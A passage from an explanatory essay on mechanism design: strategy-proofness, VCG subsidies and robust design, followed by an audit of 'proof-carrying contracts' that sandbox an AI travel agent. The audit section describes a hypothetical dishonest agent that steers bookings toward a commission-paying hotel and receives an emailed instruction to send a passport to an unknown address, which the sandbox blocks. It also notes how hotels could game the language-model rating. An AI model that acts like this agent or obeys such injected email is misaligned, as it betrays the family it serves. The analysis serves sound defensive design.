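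If each winner instead pays her own bid, the gain from dishonesty doesn't shrink as more bidders take part. When the lowest winning bid is around $50, someone who values the item at $90 saves nearly $40 by bidding just over $50.

The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call the one-price auction *strategy-proof in the large*. A mechanism has this property if honesty comes within any chosen margin of each participant's best choice once there are enough participants. The definition assumes that each participant regards the others' reports as independent draws from a single distribution in which every report is possible. Azevedo and Budish argue that the property matches experience, since the mechanisms with well-documented manipulation problems, such as the Boston school system, generally lack it.

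An auctioneer can count the bidders and estimate the cost of having too few, but she can't do the same for most of the preconditions on the VCG list. But the result is of little use when three mobile companies are bidding for a country's spectrum.

Another approach is to remove assumptions about what people know. In 1987 Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming that everyone shares precise knowledge of everyone else's beliefs, and urged them to weaken such assumptions step by step. Economists now call this advice the Wilson doctrine. It matters when setting a minimum price, for example, because a seller can't work out the best minimum without knowing how bidders' values are distributed.

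Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed in 1996 that a seller who knows nothing about the distribution of bidders' values can do better by finding one more bidder than by learning the distribution. If two bidders' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, a second-price auction with the best minimum price raises $41.67 on average. With three such bidders and no minimum, it raises $50. The result still requires that the bidders' values be independent and come from the same reasonably regular distribution.

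Robust mechanism design studies rules that work whatever participants believe about one another. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proved in 2005 that, in a wide class of settings, such rules must make honesty each participant's best choice whatever the others know, provided the others are honest too. When values are private, this means honesty must be a dominant strategy. So a designer who wants to assume nothing about beliefs may need exact truthfulness.

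### Is exact truthfulness worth its price?

Rothkopf saw little practical value in sacrificing everything else to preserve exact truthfulness. He pointed out that calling VCG efficient in two-sided markets ignores the harm done by the taxes that would fund its subsidy. In the earlier example of a buyer and an owner whose values lie between 0 and 1, VCG captures the whole gain from trade but needs a subsidy as large as that gain. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy 30 cents, VCG delivers only 70% of the possible gain, while a fixed price of 0.5 delivers 75% and needs no subsidy.

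But honesty is a dominant strategy under the fixed price too, although the exchange gives up perfect efficiency. The designers of the American incentive auction made a similar choice when they accepted that a slow solver would sometimes make the government overpay.

Rothkopf's criticism is therefore strongest when people insist on truthfulness and perfect efficiency together. He also saw VCG as a useful point of comparison for theorists, because predicting how people will bid in a package auction is extremely hard under most rules and much easier under VCG. He considered Vickrey's single-item auction an excellent model of many open procurement auctions, in which companies see only the best bid so far.

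### Auditing a contract for an AI travel agent

The proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues are a good case for a full audit, because the paper states its assumptions unusually clearly. In the main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language with three rules:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000.
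- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a language model, using a prompt that both sides agreed at signing.

The agency earns €300 once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the money goes back to the family.

The agency's agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. To do anything outside, the agent has to ask the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools. With each request, it must supply a proof that the rules will hold throughout the operation, whatever the outside services reply. The Airlock writes the statement the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. It then checks the proof and either carries out the request or refuses it.

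Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets 5, then tries again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks this. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or recognise the email as a fraud.

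Once the agent has committed €900, it can book another hotel for up to *q* euros only if it proves that 900 + *q* ≤ 2,000. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would rule out a combination of one night at €900 and two at €500, which costs only €1,900.

The paper proves four results, and its authors have published machine-checked proofs in Lean:

- The protection that the two sides specified holds in the real world from the start of the contract until it closes.
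- The agency gets its money only if the goal is true when payment starts.
- The contract ends in a refund only if one of the agreed conditions for a refund has occurred.
- By the deadline, either payment or a refund has begun.

These results hold for any agent, including a hostile one. They don't guarantee that the family gets a trip, because an agent that can't find the necessary proofs books nothing.

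The proofs rest on seven assumptions about the tools, the host and the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to the two sides to decide who answers for each, and suggest some roles. For the travel contract, a reasonable division would be:

| Assumption | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | The checker's developers |
| The description of each tool covers everything that can happen while it runs, including fees and time-outs | The tool's developers and the outside services it uses |
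| The contract starts within its rules, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there | Whoever writes the contract's control software |
| The Airlock runs the agreed program and carries out exactly the request that the agent proved safe | The host, and the maker of the chip that reports which program is running |
| The Airlock's records stay true of the world | The payment provider, the booking service and the hotels |
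| Obeying the rules is enough to give the protection people wanted | The family and the agency |
| The agent has no other way to act | The Airlock's provider |

The budget depends on several of these at once. Before the Airlock asks the payment provider to authorise a payment, it records the payment's limit in a ledger. For every payment, the following must then hold:

amount charged ≤ limit the provider has set ≤ amount in the ledger

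Since the ledger total can't exceed €2,000, neither can the charges. Engineers can prove that the Airlock writes to the ledger first, but they can't prove that the provider, a separate company, enforces its limits. If it lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%, payments with limits totalling €2,000 could cost €2,100. The ledger would have to include the extra 5%, which would leave the agent just under €1,905 to commit.

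The bookings depend on more people, since a hotel can cancel even after sending a genuine confirmation. If the Airlock's record still showed a valid booking, the agency could collect its €300 for a trip that was missing a hotel night.

The seven assumptions can probably all hold together for the budget if the payment provider enforces firm limits, but the ones about tool descriptions and isolation need care. A tool description that allowed any charge at any time would cover every case, but then no booking would have a valid proof. The contract avoids this by treating the booking amount as a cap that includes fees. Isolation is harder if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, because that company sees whatever the agent sees. This includes the emails the agent downloads, but not the passport's contents, which never reach the agent. A rule that kept those emails private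 would require running the model on protected hardware.

The rule about hotels is much weaker than it looks. The Airlock enforces only that a particular model gave the hotel a score of at least 7, and a hotel could write its description to raise that score. The agency can also favour hotels that pay it a commission, as long as they score at least 7 and the total stays within €2,000.

Other harms fall outside the rules. The formal goal requires a booked hotel for each night but doesn't specify the city, so three hotels in three cities would satisfy it. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example in which the flight and hotel dates don't match, and suggest using AI to search for such cases before anyone signs. The rules also don't protect people outside the contract. For example, two companies could use the same machinery to enforce an agreement to keep prices high.

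The family could reasonably rely on this system to protect its budget and passport if it has good evidence about the payment provider and the host. The family should still look at the hotels itself. Ciliberto and colleagues leave for later work whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough to be useful.

### Reporting a guarantee

Based on their survey of published assumptions, Li and colleagues recommend that authors say how the guarantee depends on the system's starting state, describe and test the limits of the system's sensors and perception, state precisely what they assume about neural networks, and report random uncertainty in a structured way. The checklist below also covers other kinds of system and uses the travel budget as an example.

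| What to report | For the travel budget |
|---|---|
| The exact property, and the nearest things it doesn't cover | Charges stay within €2,000; the trip may still be poor value |
| The version and setting | One build of the Airlock, one payment provider and one account |
| Every precondition, including starting conditions and any hidden in definitions | The seven assumptions, and an account with no earlier payments outstanding |
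| A real deployment in which all the preconditions hold at once | A trial account on which testers try to exceed the limits |
| The evidence for each precondition, its date, and who answers for it | A proof for the ledger; test results and signed terms for the provider's limits |
| How often each precondition fails, or that nobody knows | The provider's history of charges above its limits |
| What happens after a failure | A daily comparison of charges with the ledger, and a deposit to repay any excess |
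| Which changes require a new check | New fees, a new provider or a new version of the Airlock |
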